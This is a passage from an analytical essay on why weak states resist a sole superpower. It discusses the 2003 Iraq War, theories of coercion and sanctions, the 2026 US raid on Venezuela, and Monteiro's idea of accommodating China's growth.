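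The superpower could offer the leader safe exile, but it would have trouble making the promise believable. Within a year of Slobodan Milošević's fall, the new Serbian government had sent him to The Hague to stand trial. On 17 March 2003, President George W. Bush gave Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq. The White House added that American troops would enter the country even if they left.

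### What Washington wanted from Iraq

Monteiro admits that the period of offensive dominance in the Middle East was short and provides little evidence. He relies mainly on the invasion of Iraq. By his account, the United States wanted to change Iraq's alignment and reduce its power by installing a friendly government and ending its suspected nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes.

In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and did not ask for a new government. But the Iraq Liberation Act, which President Clinton signed in October 1998, had already made it American policy to support Saddam's removal. Stieb (2023) points out in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* that Congress passed no such act for Iran or North Korea. He thinks the messy ending of the 1991 war had left much of Washington wanting to remove Saddam.

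The 1998 act fits poorly with Monteiro's chronology, which dates offensive dominance in the Middle East from late 2001. By then, the United States had already wanted to remove Iraq's government for three years. The attacks of 11 September 2001 changed how much it would risk to achieve this. Iraq's government may have found it hard to tell whether the United States only wanted to remove it or would invade to do so.

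The invasion began on 20 March 2003 and toppled Saddam in three weeks. China, France and Russia had opposed it in the Security Council, but none did much to stop it once Washington had made its determination clear.

Helfont (2023) recounts in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* that the invaders found neither the weapons nor any active ties between Saddam and Osama bin Laden. Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that he had found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it. Iraq had also destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and Duelfer saw no credible sign that it had resumed production. Saddam had wanted to rebuild these programmes, mainly because of Iran, once the United Nations lifted its sanctions, but Duelfer found no written plan to do so.

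American troops later found several thousand old chemical shells and rockets, all made before 1991, which qualified the report's findings. David Palkki, a contributor to Renouard, Cramer and colleagues' *Post-Mortem on Iraq* (2023), calls the report incomplete and warns against treating any such assessment as fact. But the report's main conclusion has held up, because nobody has found a programme that was active in 2003.

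Both hawks and sceptics can cite Duelfer's findings. Iraq was no immediate danger, so a preventive war was a mistake given the facts, but Saddam's hopes for the future were roughly what American officials feared.

### What Saddam expected

After the invasion, the American military had Kevin Woods and several colleagues interview captured Iraqi leaders and study captured documents. Their *Iraqi Perspectives Report* (2006) is the main source for what Saddam expected. Tariq Aziz told them that Iraq had given France and Russia large contracts on the understanding that they would support it on sanctions. Saddam thought that these interests, and France's wish to show that its veto still mattered, would lead the two countries to block a war.

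If they failed, he expected the Americans to stop short of Baghdad, as they had in 1991, and he still doubted that they would bear heavy casualties. He was at least as worried about a coup or a Shia uprising like the one that had followed the 1991 war. His army left many bridges standing because he might need them to move troops against rebels. On 30 March, ten days into the invasion, his office told the foreign minister to inform France and Russia that Iraq was winning and would accept only an unconditional American withdrawal.

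Some of the captured officials had reasons to make Saddam look foolish and themselves powerless. The 30 March message is stronger evidence because it dates from the war and was not written for American interrogators.

These expectations suggest that Saddam was less desperate than the ruler in Monteiro's account of offensive dominance. He apparently thought he had a good chance of keeping power, not just a choice between two ways of losing it, and this would have led him to resist even fairly moderate demands. Distrust of Washington and overconfidence both made fighting look better to him than yielding, and we cannot tell from the record how he would have acted with only one of them. In terms of the numerical example, he may have put his chance of surviving a war well above 20 per cent.

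### Why he did not prove that he had disarmed

Saddam could have helped himself by showing that the weapons were gone. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, attributes his failure to a problem that any government caught cheating may face. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), she argues that the Iraqi leadership had to decide how much to reveal when neither further revelations nor continued denials would get the sanctions lifted.

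The problem began in the summer of 1991, when Iraq secretly destroyed many of its forbidden weapons, along with much of the evidence that it had done so. In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq feared what he would reveal, so it disclosed far more about its biological weapons and handed over a large store of documents. The disclosures were a step towards compliance, but they also showed inspectors that Iraq had been lying for four years.

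It was also doubtful that Iraq would be rewarded for honesty. The Security Council had promised in 1991 to end its ban on Iraqi exports once Iraq disarmed. But in March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Because the United States could veto a Council decision to lift the sanctions, Saddam had good reason to think that disarming would not end them. This is the superpower's commitment problem, and it existed well before the United States adopted offensive dominance.

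Braut-Hegghammer's other explanation is that the leadership could not fully control its subordinates, which economists call a principal-agent problem. In a lecture, she also described how Iraqi officials disagreed about what to disclose and what to deny. An official who had hidden documents or lied to inspectors on earlier orders might fear punishment for admitting it, whatever the current orders were. Saddam therefore could not be sure that his own state had complied.

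Even sincere compliance could look like cheating. Woods and his colleagues describe a message telling Iraqi officers to remove the words "nerve agents" from their radio instructions. They think the order was meant to avoid making inspectors suspicious. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, played an intercept of it to the Security Council as evidence of concealment.

The journalist Steve Coll adds another reason in *The Achilles Trap* (2024), which draws on recordings Saddam made of his own meetings. Saddam thought the CIA was almost all-knowing, so he assumed Washington already knew he had no weapons of mass destruction and was using the accusation as an excuse. He saw little point in proving he had none. If Coll is right, Saddam did not believe that the United States was uncertain about his weapons, and Debs and Monteiro's theory depends on that uncertainty.

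Saddam may also have wanted Iran to remain unsure, as Lake suggested. He told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react to his keeping inspectors out. This helps explain why he excluded them from 1998 to 2002. It fits the last months before the war less well, because Iraq had by then readmitted inspectors and was loudly denying that it had any weapons, which it would probably have avoided doing if it wanted Iran to believe it had them.

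### Why the United States chose war

Debs and Monteiro argue that the United States invaded Iraq because it feared a hidden nuclear programme and had become less tolerant of doubt after 11 September. On the blog Duck of Minerva, they call that fear Washington's main motive. Their explanation does not by itself answer the question Taliaferro raises in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, which is why the United States attacked Iraq and not Iran.

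The preventive-war calculation partly explains why Washington attacked Iraq rather than Iran. Iran had almost three times as many people, and no recent war had destroyed much of its army, so attacking it would have cost more. But Taliaferro's question is still a good one, because Iran's Natanz and Arak nuclear sites became public in August 2002, while the evidence against Iraq was getting no better. Washington attacked the country whose nuclear programme was least certain, which Debs and Monteiro's model allows for but does not predict.

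Ahsan Butt, a political scientist at George Mason University, rejects the weapons explanation altogether in *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?* (2019). He argues that the attacks of 11 September damaged America's reputation as a power that nobody dared to challenge, and that the United States wanted to restore it by winning a "performative war", fought mainly for its effect on onlookers. In his account, Afghanistan was too weak to serve this purpose alone, while Iraq was isolated, had defied Washington for years and looked easy to beat. He quotes Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defence, saying on the day of the attacks that America had to bomb something besides Afghanistan to show that it was "big and strong".

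Butt drops Fearon's assumption that fighting brings only costs. If the superpower gains a reputation worth *r* from the fighting itself, the room for a deal shrinks from *c(s)* + *c(w)* to *c(s)* + *c(w)* − *r*, and it disappears when *r* is larger than the combined cost. Butt argues that *r* was larger in the case of Iraq, so nothing Saddam offered could have prevented the war.

Melvyn Leffler, a historian who interviewed many of the officials involved, gives a third explanation in *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023). He argues that the officials feared another attack and felt responsible for preventing it, and that their great confidence in American power led them to neglect what would follow an invasion. Stieb puts Leffler, Debs and Monteiro in a "security school", and Butt in a "hegemony school" whose other members include critics of America's wish to spread democracy.

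| Explanation | Why Iraq? | Why 2003? | Could Iraq have avoided war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debs and Monteiro | Washington suspected a hidden programme and expected a cheap war | The attacks of 2001 made doubt less tolerable | Yes, by removing enough doubt about present and future programmes |
| Leffler | Iraq seemed to combine forbidden weapons, hostility and links to terrorists | Officials feared another attack and trusted American power | Probably, by complying fully before early 2003 |
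| Butt | It was defiant, isolated and weak | The attacks of 2001 had damaged America's standing | No |

### What evidence separates the explanations

As Butt says, official statements are poor evidence because the administration made them while trying to win support for the war. He notes that Debs and Monteiro support their account of American motives with four quotations, three from the public case for war and one from the memoirs of Condoleezza Rice, who was national security adviser when the war began. Leffler's interviews came later, but the people he spoke to had reputations to protect.

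Internal documents have not settled the matter either. On 11 October 2001 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, wrote to Bush that they needed to "deal with Saddam" and could work out a strategy later. Butt takes this as a sign that the two men had already agreed on regime change. Leffler thinks it shows only a loose timetable for putting pressure on Iraq. Stieb concludes that new documents will not necessarily reconcile the two schools.

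Officials' actions are more useful evidence. If fear of weapons drove the decision, one would expect the White House to have asked its intelligence agencies for their best assessment before choosing war, but it did not. Senators requested the full estimate of October 2002, after the administration had begun to make its public case. Earlier that year, according to Butt, the agencies had not ranked Iraq among their five most pressing concerns. This counts against Debs and Monteiro's view that the government weighed probabilities. It counts less against Leffler's account, because frightened officials who are already sure of a danger may see no need to ask for an assessment.

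The inspections are another test. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Hans Blix, the chief inspector for chemical and biological weapons, asked for a few more months. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. Debs and Monteiro can answer that inspectors could not rule out a future weapons programme, but if so, even a very cooperative Iraq would have struggled to avoid war, and their theory leads to almost the same prediction as Butt's.

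Scholars also disagree about when Bush decided to invade Iraq. Leffler puts the decision in January 2003 and sees the return to the United Nations as a real attempt to disarm Iraq peacefully. Michael Mazarr thinks the administration was committed to Saddam's downfall by December 2001, long before any formal decision. Stieb agrees with Mazarr because the administration had already argued that containment could not deal with Iraq, and it set a standard for the inspections that Iraq was almost certain to fail. An early commitment would fit Butt's argument well, but officials who were simply convinced of the danger might also have committed themselves early.

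Stieb suggests that each school explains a different part of the decision. Fear after 11 September explains the war's timing, since the United States had already wanted to preserve its dominance for a decade and had not invaded Iraq. The ambitions and old quarrels of the 1990s explain the choice of Iraq. This seems the best reading of the evidence, and it gives Butt's reputational motive a smaller role. A wish to look strong may have made the war more attractive to Rumsfeld and others. But showing that this wish ruled out any bargain would require a case in which Washington rejected an offer that met its stated demands, and Saddam never made such an offer.

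The dispute affects what a weak state can do to protect itself. If Debs and Monteiro are right, better inspections and earlier openness about weapons can prevent such wars. If Butt is right, a weak and unpopular government is in danger whenever someone else humiliates the superpower, no matter what that government does about its weapons.

Renouard and colleagues also disagree about the officials' honesty. Jane Cramer argues that Rumsfeld and Vice President Dick Cheney lied about the intelligence. She cites the Senate intelligence committee's finding that the administration repeatedly presented intelligence as fact when it was unsubstantiated, contradicted or even non-existent. Palkki thinks senior officials exaggerated a story they sincerely believed. Both can be partly right, since a person can believe a threat exists and still lie about the strength of the evidence.

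### Afghanistan, 2001

The start of the war in Afghanistan supports Wohlforth's doubt that Monteiro's theory covers it. On 20 September 2001 Bush demanded that the Taliban hand over the leaders of al-Qaeda and close its training camps, or "share in their fate". The Taliban asked for evidence of bin Laden's guilt and did not give him up. American bombing began on 7 October, and Kabul fell on 13 November.

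The Taliban had followed neither of Monteiro's main routes to war, and Washington's initial demand was one their government could have survived, since Bush's wording implied that they might stay in power if they gave up their guests. Their leader, Mullah Omar, may have thought that he would lose his authority among his followers if he surrendered a fellow Muslim to the United States. If so, he resembled the ruler in Monteiro's account, except that the danger came from his own supporters rather than the superpower.

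The attacks of 11 September also gave the United States a reason to fight that any powerful state would have had, with or without rivals, so unipolarity does little to explain why the invasion of Afghanistan happened. It does help to explain why the invasion was so easy. Pakistan, the Taliban's main backer, abandoned them under American pressure, and Russia accepted American bases in Central Asia. In the 1980s, the United States had armed the Afghans who were fighting the Soviet army. The American victory was less complete than it seemed, because the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021.

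### What usually follows regime change

For *Catastrophic Success* (2021), the political scientist Alexander Downes collected every successful foreign-imposed regime change he could find since 1816, about 120 in total, including those in Iraq and Afghanistan. He counted coups organised by foreign governments as well as invasions. He found that regime change makes civil war more likely in the target country, and that roughly a third of the cases led to one within ten years. Leaders installed by foreigners were also more likely to lose power violently. On average, regime change did not reduce the risk of conflict between the intervening state and its target.

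Downes's first reason is that an invasion can break up the defeated army and leave thousands of armed men without pay or a future. In May 2003 the American occupation authority dissolved Iraq's armed forces and barred senior members of the ruling Baath Party from public jobs, and many of these men joined the insurgency. Downes's second reason is that the new leader's foreign patrons and his own people want different policies, and he can lose office by disappointing either.

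Iraq illustrates the second problem. Its elected leaders depended on American troops but also on Shia parties with ties to Iran. In 2011 Iraq and the United States could not agree on legal immunity for American soldiers, so the soldiers left. Some returned in 2014 to fight the Islamic State. The United States had invaded partly to change Iraq's alignment, but Iran gained much of the influence there.

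Other studies qualify these findings. Downes and Jonathan Monten found in 2013 that regime change rarely brings democracy, but is more likely to do so in richer and less divided countries. Nigel Lo, Barry Hashimoto and Dan Reiter studied wars from 1914 to 2001 and found in 2008 that peace between former enemies lasts longer when a war ends in regime change. They looked only at states that had fought a war, whereas Downes also counted coups and other interventions. West Germany and Japan after 1945 are the best-known successes, but both were industrial countries with experienced civil services and soon needed American protection from the Soviet Union.

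Downes's result may partly reflect which countries interveners choose. Many are poor or already in crisis, and some would have had civil wars anyway. Statistical comparisons can adjust only for differences that researchers can measure. Still, someone deciding whether to invade needs to know how such countries usually turn out, and the record is discouraging whatever the cause.

The Iraq War cost far more than officials had predicted. In late 2002 the White House budget director estimated that a war would cost $50 billion to $60 billion. In March 2023 Neta Crawford of the Costs of War project at Brown University estimated that the United States had spent about $1.8 trillion on its wars in Iraq and Syria since 2003. Her total is about $2.9 trillion including veterans' future care up to 2050.

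She estimated that violence had killed between 280,000 and 315,000 people in Iraq, most of them civilians. Paul MacDonald, in the collection by Renouard and colleagues, puts Iraqi civilian deaths at 200,000. Neither estimate includes people who died because the war had ruined hospitals, water supplies or livelihoods, and estimates of those deaths vary widely. About 4,500 American service members also died.

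Nearly all of this cost came after the three weeks in which the United States defeated Iraq's army. Lake objected that the Bush administration had failed to consider these later costs. Monteiro's judgement that the United States can afford its wars against weak states may still hold, since the sums are small compared with the US economy, which produced more than $25 trillion in 2022 alone. But the cost of a war for regime change is much harder to predict than that of a war like the one in 1991, when the coalition could stop once Iraq had left Kuwait. The United States still had around 2,500 troops in Iraq in 2023, twenty years after the invasion.

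## Pressure short of war, and why weak states often resist it

The cost of the Iraq War gives a superpower good reason to try coercion, which means using threats, sanctions or limited force to change another state's behaviour without a full war. Since everyone can see that the superpower would win a war, a threat should usually be enough.

American threats have still often failed, although Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain found in *Cheap Threats* (2016) that the United States always followed through when it threatened force to change a state's behaviour. She and two other political scientists, Todd Sechser and Phil Haun, have each explained why weak states refuse anyway.

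### Deterring and compelling

The strategist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrent threats, meant to stop a state from doing something it has not yet done, from compellent threats, meant to make it give something up or change what it is already doing. A warning to Iraq not to invade Kuwait would have been deterrence. The demand that it leave, backed by an army in Saudi Arabia, was an attempt to compel.

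Scholars generally think it is harder to compel a state to change course than to deter it from acting. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) brings together their reasons. The state making the demand has to act first, so its opponent may doubt that it will. A government that gives in may invite more demands, while one that refrains from attacking has conceded nothing. Retreat is also humiliating, and people tend to fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new.

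The two sides may disagree about which kind of threat is being made. In the 1950s, Washington saw its threats to protect Taiwan as deterrent, but Beijing saw them as a demand to accept the division of China.

Defensive dominance, in which a superpower seeks only to preserve the status quo, involves compelling weak states as well as deterring them. Once a weak state has taken land or started a weapons programme, restoring the status quo means making it undo what it has done. This is especially likely when the superpower has not made clear in advance what it will defend, as in Kuwait.

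### How often threats succeed

Sechser looked for every case between 1918 and 2001 in which one state explicitly demanded that another change the status quo and threatened force if it refused. He found 210, and the target complied fully in 87 (41 per cent). Threats from stronger states did not seem to succeed more often.

| Who made the threat | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| A state that spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36 per cent |
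| A state that spent less | 47 | 60 per cent |
| A nuclear state threatening a non-nuclear one | 33 | 18 per cent |
| All other cases | 177 | 46 per cent |

This does not mean that strength makes threats less effective, because a weaker state will rarely threaten a stronger one unless it has some reason to expect a concession. Powerful states also get many concessions without making threats, and Sechser counts only demands that were stated openly, so his figures probably understate what power achieves. Still, they include 104 cases in which a state with the larger military budget made a threat and did not get full compliance.

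### Sechser: the fear of further demands

Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that weak states refuse demands partly to protect their reputations, because a state that gives way easily may face another demand later. The stronger state can compensate by asking for less or offering something in return, but it has to know how much the weak state values its reputation, and Sechser thinks powerful states tend to underestimate this.

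An example with invented numbers, based on his later model in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, illustrates this. Suppose a superpower has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over something worth 1. War would cost the superpower 0.10, a tough weak state 0.10 and a soft one 0.30, and the superpower cannot tell which kind it faces. A tough state expects 0.30 from fighting (0.40 minus 0.10), so it will accept any demand up to 0.70. A soft state expects only 0.10, so in a single dispute it would give up as much as 0.90.

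Now suppose both sides expect another dispute later, which they value at half as much because it is further off and may never happen.

- **The soft state accepts a demand for 0.90.** It keeps 0.10. The superpower has learned that it is soft and demands 0.90 again, which leaves it another 0.10, worth 0.05 today. Its total is 0.15.
- **The soft state fights.** It expects 0.10 from the war. The superpower then takes it for a tough state and later demands only 0.70, which leaves it 0.30, worth 0.15 today. Its total is 0.25.

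The soft state therefore fights over a demand it would have accepted if it had believed no others would follow. To avoid this, the superpower has to lower its demand by 0.10, to 0.80. The reduction equals the value the state places on its reputation.

A superpower that has no plans for another dispute may see no reason to demand less. If it valued a later dispute at a tenth instead of a half, it would think a demand for 0.88 was safe and end up at war with a state that would have accepted a demand for 0.80.

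Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, adds that power also leads the stronger side to demand more. With these numbers, the superpower does better by making the larger demand, and risking a refusal, as long as it thinks the chance of facing a tough state is below one half. If it could fight without losing lives or money, it would take that risk as long as the chance was below two-thirds. If AI or anything else reduced those losses, the superpower would therefore make demands that more states refuse.

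Sechser's main historical case is Finland, which rejected Soviet demands for territory and bases in the autumn of 1939. The Soviet Union attacked on 30 November and, after more than three months of fighting, took more land than it had first demanded. Perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that same autumn, and Moscow annexed all three in 1940. Finland, which stayed independent, had good reason to fear further demands.

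Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, tested the idea on more than 200 threats and found that states give way more readily when they do not expect further challenges. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that greater power makes a state's threats more credible but its promises of restraint less credible. They supported this with a survey of Americans about an imaginary dispute with China, which is weaker evidence about how the rulers of small states think.

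This is the superpower's commitment problem again. The model has an important limit in wars against a sole superpower, because a weak government benefits from fighting only if it survives the first fight, as Finland's did and Saddam Hussein's did in 1991. Preparing for later disputes cannot explain why a government resists when it expects the superpower to overthrow it.

### Haun: demands a government cannot survive

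Haun (2015) focuses on the government's survival. *Coercion, Survival and War* examines 30 crises between the United States and much weaker states, the latest in 2003. The United States tried coercion in 23 of them, and it failed about half the time. Most often it failed because the United States had demanded something that threatened the weak state's survival, and the weak state resisted for as long as it had the means. The dissertation behind the book, *On death ground*, also covers other great powers. In it, Haun counted 116 unequal conflicts between 1918 and 2003 and found that coercion had worked in just over half of the crises.

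Haun argues that a great power sometimes makes a demand it knows will be refused, because it has already decided on war and a refusal makes the war easier to justify at home and to allies. Austria's ultimatum to Serbia in July 1914 is the classic example. On this view, counting such refusals as failed coercion makes coercion look less effective than it is.

Haun's account explains very well why rulers resist demands for a change of ruler. But Sechser's dataset contains only 23 episodes in which a state demanded a change of leader or official. Even if every target had refused, these would make up fewer than a fifth of the 123 threats that did not bring full compliance. Haun's account must also cover other demands, because a ruler can also fall after giving up land or weapons. Scholars have to judge how dangerous a concession would have been, and those who already know that the ruler refused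 may be inclined to judge it very dangerous.

### Pfundstein Chamberlain: force that costs too little

Pfundstein Chamberlain thinks weak states resist American threats because the United States can fight with little sacrifice. A threat shows resolve if only a determined government would make it. Since the later Cold War, the United States has reduced the burden of using force by relying on volunteer soldiers, contractors, precision weapons, drones, allied help and borrowed money, so an attack is weak evidence of how much Washington cares. In her case studies of Iraq in 1991 and 2003 and Libya in 2011, the rulers expected some bombing but thought the Americans would soon lose interest.

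Her data cover American threats from 1945 to 2007. In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, a review of the book, Sechser writes that the comparison rests on 19 cases. The United States succeeded in 55 per cent of the eleven Cold War cases and 25 per cent of the eight later ones. A gap that large could easily arise by chance in so few cases.

Sechser also disputes three of the Cold War successes. There is no evidence that a rumoured nuclear threat reached China in 1953. In 1970 mechanical breakdowns and Jordanian resistance stopped Syria's tanks, while the American fleet was there to deter the Soviet Union. In January 1973, after the American bombing of Hanoi, North Vietnam signed almost the same agreement it had accepted three months earlier. Without those three cases, the Cold War success rate falls to 27 per cent, and the decline she set out to explain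 disappears.

Sechser's second objection seems to me the stronger one. If force were really cheap, a weak state would have no reason to doubt that the superpower would keep using it. But the long ground war needed to defeat a stubborn opponent is still expensive. When President Obama announced in 2011 that he would send no ground troops to Libya, Muammar Gaddafi learned how far the United States would go. Sechser concludes that such threats fail because they make the limits of American interest too clear.

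### Where the three accounts part

| | Evidence | Why the weak state refuses | What would make it comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser | 210 threats by all kinds of states, 41 per cent obeyed in full | It expects more demands | A smaller demand, a payment or a believable promise to stop |
| Haun | 23 American attempts at coercion, about half successful | The government would not survive complying | A demand it can survive |
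| Pfundstein Chamberlain | 19 American threats, 55 per cent successful in the Cold War and 25 per cent after it | It doubts that the superpower will persist | A threat that visibly costs the superpower something |

The success rates are not comparable because each author counts different cases. Sechser looks only at whether the target obeyed a threat, while Haun also counts limited force as coercion.

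Sechser and Haun would both advise a superpower to ask for less, but for different reasons, so they could disagree about a demand that is already modest. A demand to admit weapons inspectors may not endanger a government, so Haun would expect it to work. Sechser would still expect resistance if the government thought a bigger demand would follow. If the demand is that the ruler leave office, a promise to ask for nothing more gives him little reason to comply.

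Sechser and Pfundstein Chamberlain both expect weak states to refuse more often when a superpower can use force with less sacrifice. Sechser argues that the superpower then demands more, while Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that weak states find its threats less believable. If she is right, weak states should now refuse even small demands more often, but the eight cases since the Cold War are too few to test this yet.

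### After a refusal

When a weak state refuses a superpower's demand, the superpower can back down, settle for part of what it wanted or carry out its threat. Pfundstein Chamberlain finds that the United States always carries out its threats, which makes failed coercion an important route to war. Sechser notes that American operations against Afghanistan, Serbia, Libya, Iraq and Syria all grew partly out of failed demands.

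There is only poor evidence for the common claim by leaders that they must follow through on a threat so that others will believe the next one. Pfundstein Chamberlain found that the success of American threats did not depend on whether Washington had carried out earlier ones. War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?* disputes this conclusion. According to UVA Today, Sechser's own research suggests that following through brings "few reputation benefits" and considerable reputation costs. In terms of his model, an attack shows that the superpower means its threats, but also that it is willing to prey on weak states. If so, the wars Monteiro describes do not make other recalcitrant states more likely to comply, and the superpower has to fight each war separately.

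### Economic sanctions

Sanctions let a superpower hurt a weak state without attacking it, but their record is no better than that of military threats. The 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and their colleagues, judged about a third of 204 cases at least partly successful. As Haun would expect, sanctions worked about half the time when the aim was a modest change of policy, but in only 31 per cent of cases when it was regime change.

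Even a success rate of one third may be too high. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition and accepted only five. In many of the others, military force had settled the dispute. Daniel Drezner, by contrast, has argued that the most effective sanctions are never imposed, because the target gives way when threatened. Those cases are easy to miss, just as Sechser's count leaves out weak states that yield before anyone threatens them.

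Sanctions can do great harm without changing a government's mind. A 2025 study of 152 countries by Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot, published in *The Lancet Global Health*, linked sanctions imposed without United Nations approval to about 564,000 deaths a year. Countries under sanctions are often in crisis already, and the study's statistical adjustments may not fully separate the effects of sanctions from those of the crisis. But sanctions can clearly do the most harm to people who have no say in the decision the superpower wants to change.

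Iran has both yielded to pressure and resisted it. Sanctions helped bring it to the 2015 nuclear agreement, whose terms its government could survive. Iran was keeping to the agreement's limits when the United States restored its sanctions in 2018, and afterward it enriched more uranium. United Nations sanctions returned in September 2025 but have not brought inspectors back to the bombed nuclear sites.

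### Venezuela, 2025–26

The United States tried almost every kind of pressure on Venezuela before it used force. It restricted the government's borrowing in 2017. In January 2019 it cut off most American trade in Venezuelan oil and recognised an opposition leader, Juan Guaidó, as president in place of Nicolás Maduro, but Maduro stayed in power. In October 2023 Washington eased the oil sanctions in return for a promise of competitive elections. Maduro's government then kept the leading opposition candidate, María Corina Machado, off the ballot, and most of the sanctions came back in April 2024. Maduro claimed victory that July, although tally sheets collected by the opposition showed that its replacement candidate had won easily.

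In August 2025 the Trump administration doubled its reward for information leading to Maduro's arrest to $50 million and sent warships to the Caribbean. On 2 September American forces began destroying boats that they said were carrying drugs, and by the end of the year they had killed more than 100 people. The administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. But the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, told *Vanity Fair* that Trump wanted to keep blowing up boats "until Maduro cries uncle".

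Maduro did try to bargain. Trump confirmed in October that Maduro had offered extensive concessions, which according to *The New York Times* included a large American role in Venezuelan oil. Reuters reported that in a phone call on 21 November Maduro also offered to leave the country if he and his family received full legal amnesty, an end to American sanctions and the closing of a case at the International Criminal Court. Trump rejected most of these conditions and gave him a week to leave. In December the United States began seizing oil tankers and announced a blockade of those under sanctions.

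On 3 January 2026, between about 2:00 and 4:30 a.m., American aircraft bombed targets in and around Caracas while special forces captured Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores. The operation killed 32 Cuban military and security personnel and two civilians. One count puts the Venezuelan military dead at 23 and another at 47. Seven American soldiers were wounded and none died.

The administration called the raid a law-enforcement operation in which the armed forces helped arrest two people under American indictment. Congress had not authorised it. The United Nations Charter forbids force on another state's territory except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and makes no exception for arrests. Many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America condemned the raid as a breach of international law, while many in Europe supported it or avoided judging it.

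Maduro and Flores pleaded not guilty in New York. Washington had not recognised Maduro as president since 2019, which weakens his claim to head-of-state immunity. American courts refused that immunity to Manuel Noriega, the ruler of Panama, whom US forces seized after invading in December 1989.

Trump said the United States would "run" Venezuela until there was a transition, but it left the ruling party in office. Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's vice president, became acting president on 5 January. Trump warned publicly that she would fare worse than Maduro if she did not cooperate. Her government opened the oil industry to private companies and gave Washington a large say in its finances and foreign policy, and the United States lifted its sanctions on the oil trade. By 8 March it had freed 621 political prisoners. Talks with the opposition began in August, and Machado has since returned from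 ten months abroad, but Venezuela has not yet elected a new president.

Haun's account fits best. Maduro was willing to give up oil, and perhaps his office, but not without protection from prison. Once the demand no longer included removing the government, his colleagues accepted terms at least as harsh as those he had offered. The *Miami Herald* had reported in October that Rodríguez and her brother had proposed to Washington a government without Maduro. Rodríguez denied this. If the report was right, the threat was more to Maduro's survival than to the regime's. That difference matters when the ruler makes the decision and his subordinates can stay in power without him.

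Sechser's account explains Rodríguez's response less well. Trump made it plain that his demands on her would continue, which should have given her a reason to resist. She gave way, probably because the raid had shown that she could lose everything by resisting and would gain no reputation worth having. Sechser's argument fits the period before the raid better, since Maduro could hardly trust the promise of a government that had tried to remove him for six years.

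Pfundstein Chamberlain's account may explain part of Maduro's delay. Sinking small boats required almost no sacrifice from the United States and did not show that it would attack Caracas. If he thought Americans would not accept a long occupation, he may well have been right, but the United States did not need one to seize him. But he cannot have thought the threat was empty, because he had offered so much.

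Roughly 60 to 80 people died on 3 January, far fewer than the 1,000 battle deaths that scholars commonly require to call a conflict a war. Monteiro's theory is about wars, so a test of it that counts wars would leave this case out, even though the United States had used force to replace a weak state's leader and change its alignment.

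## Letting rival economies grow, and how that bears on wars with weak states

Monteiro describes American economic strategy after the Cold War as accommodation, in which the superpower leaves states that might one day match its forces around the world free to trade, invest and buy raw materials. The term applies only to these potential rivals. The United States also spent years trying to damage the economies of Iraq, Iran and Venezuela, but sanctions on Venezuela, for example, fall outside the definition because Venezuela could not become a rival, however fast it grew.

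The choice still affects weak states, because it shapes how much a major power would lose by defending one of them against the superpower.

### Why a growing power might leave American dominance alone

Many scholars expect a country that grows rich to build armed forces to match. Monteiro treats this as a choice and asks what would give a government reason to make it.

In a world without nuclear weapons, a state can protect itself from a stronger one only by matching its forces, alone or with allies, so one state's dominance soon provokes others to arm. A state that can destroy an attacker's cities with nuclear weapons does not need an equal navy. China could therefore feel safe with a small nuclear arsenal while the United States spent several times as much on its military.

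Nuclear weapons do not protect an economy, though. A superpower could threaten a major power's survival in the long run by cutting off its trade or by extending its military position in the major power's region. Monteiro therefore argues that, to avoid giving the major power a reason to catch up, the superpower must let its economy grow and leave the regional status quo alone. While both conditions hold, the major power would gain little safety from forces that could fight on other continents, and using them could lead to nuclear war. If the superpower breaks either condition, the major power has reason to keep arming until it equals the superpower.

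China is Monteiro's main evidence. In the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, he notes that China's economy was already larger, relative to the American one, than the Soviet economy had ever been, yet China had remained a regional military power. Scholars who think American dominance will last usually argue that the gap is too wide for anyone to close. In his 2013 outline, Monteiro rejects this argument after comparing China with earlier challengers.

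Monteiro's recommendation of defensive accommodation follows from the two conditions. In a *Book review* (2015), the political scientist Oliver Stuenkel reports that Monteiro thinks the United States can afford the frequent wars with minor powers that this strategy brings, because American defence spending had not exceeded 5 per cent of GDP in two decades.

Wars with weak states result partly from the success of letting rival economies grow. A major power that prospers under American dominance has little reason to quarrel with Washington over a distant government. Weak states that defy the superpower are then in extreme self-help, with no major power to protect them. Accommodating China therefore helps make wars like the one in Iraq possible.

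The strategy also requires much less restraint in some regions than in others. Monteiro told the roundtable that the American turn to offensive dominance in the Middle East had no competition cost, because no state there had an economy large enough to support a great power.

### Would China settle for survival?

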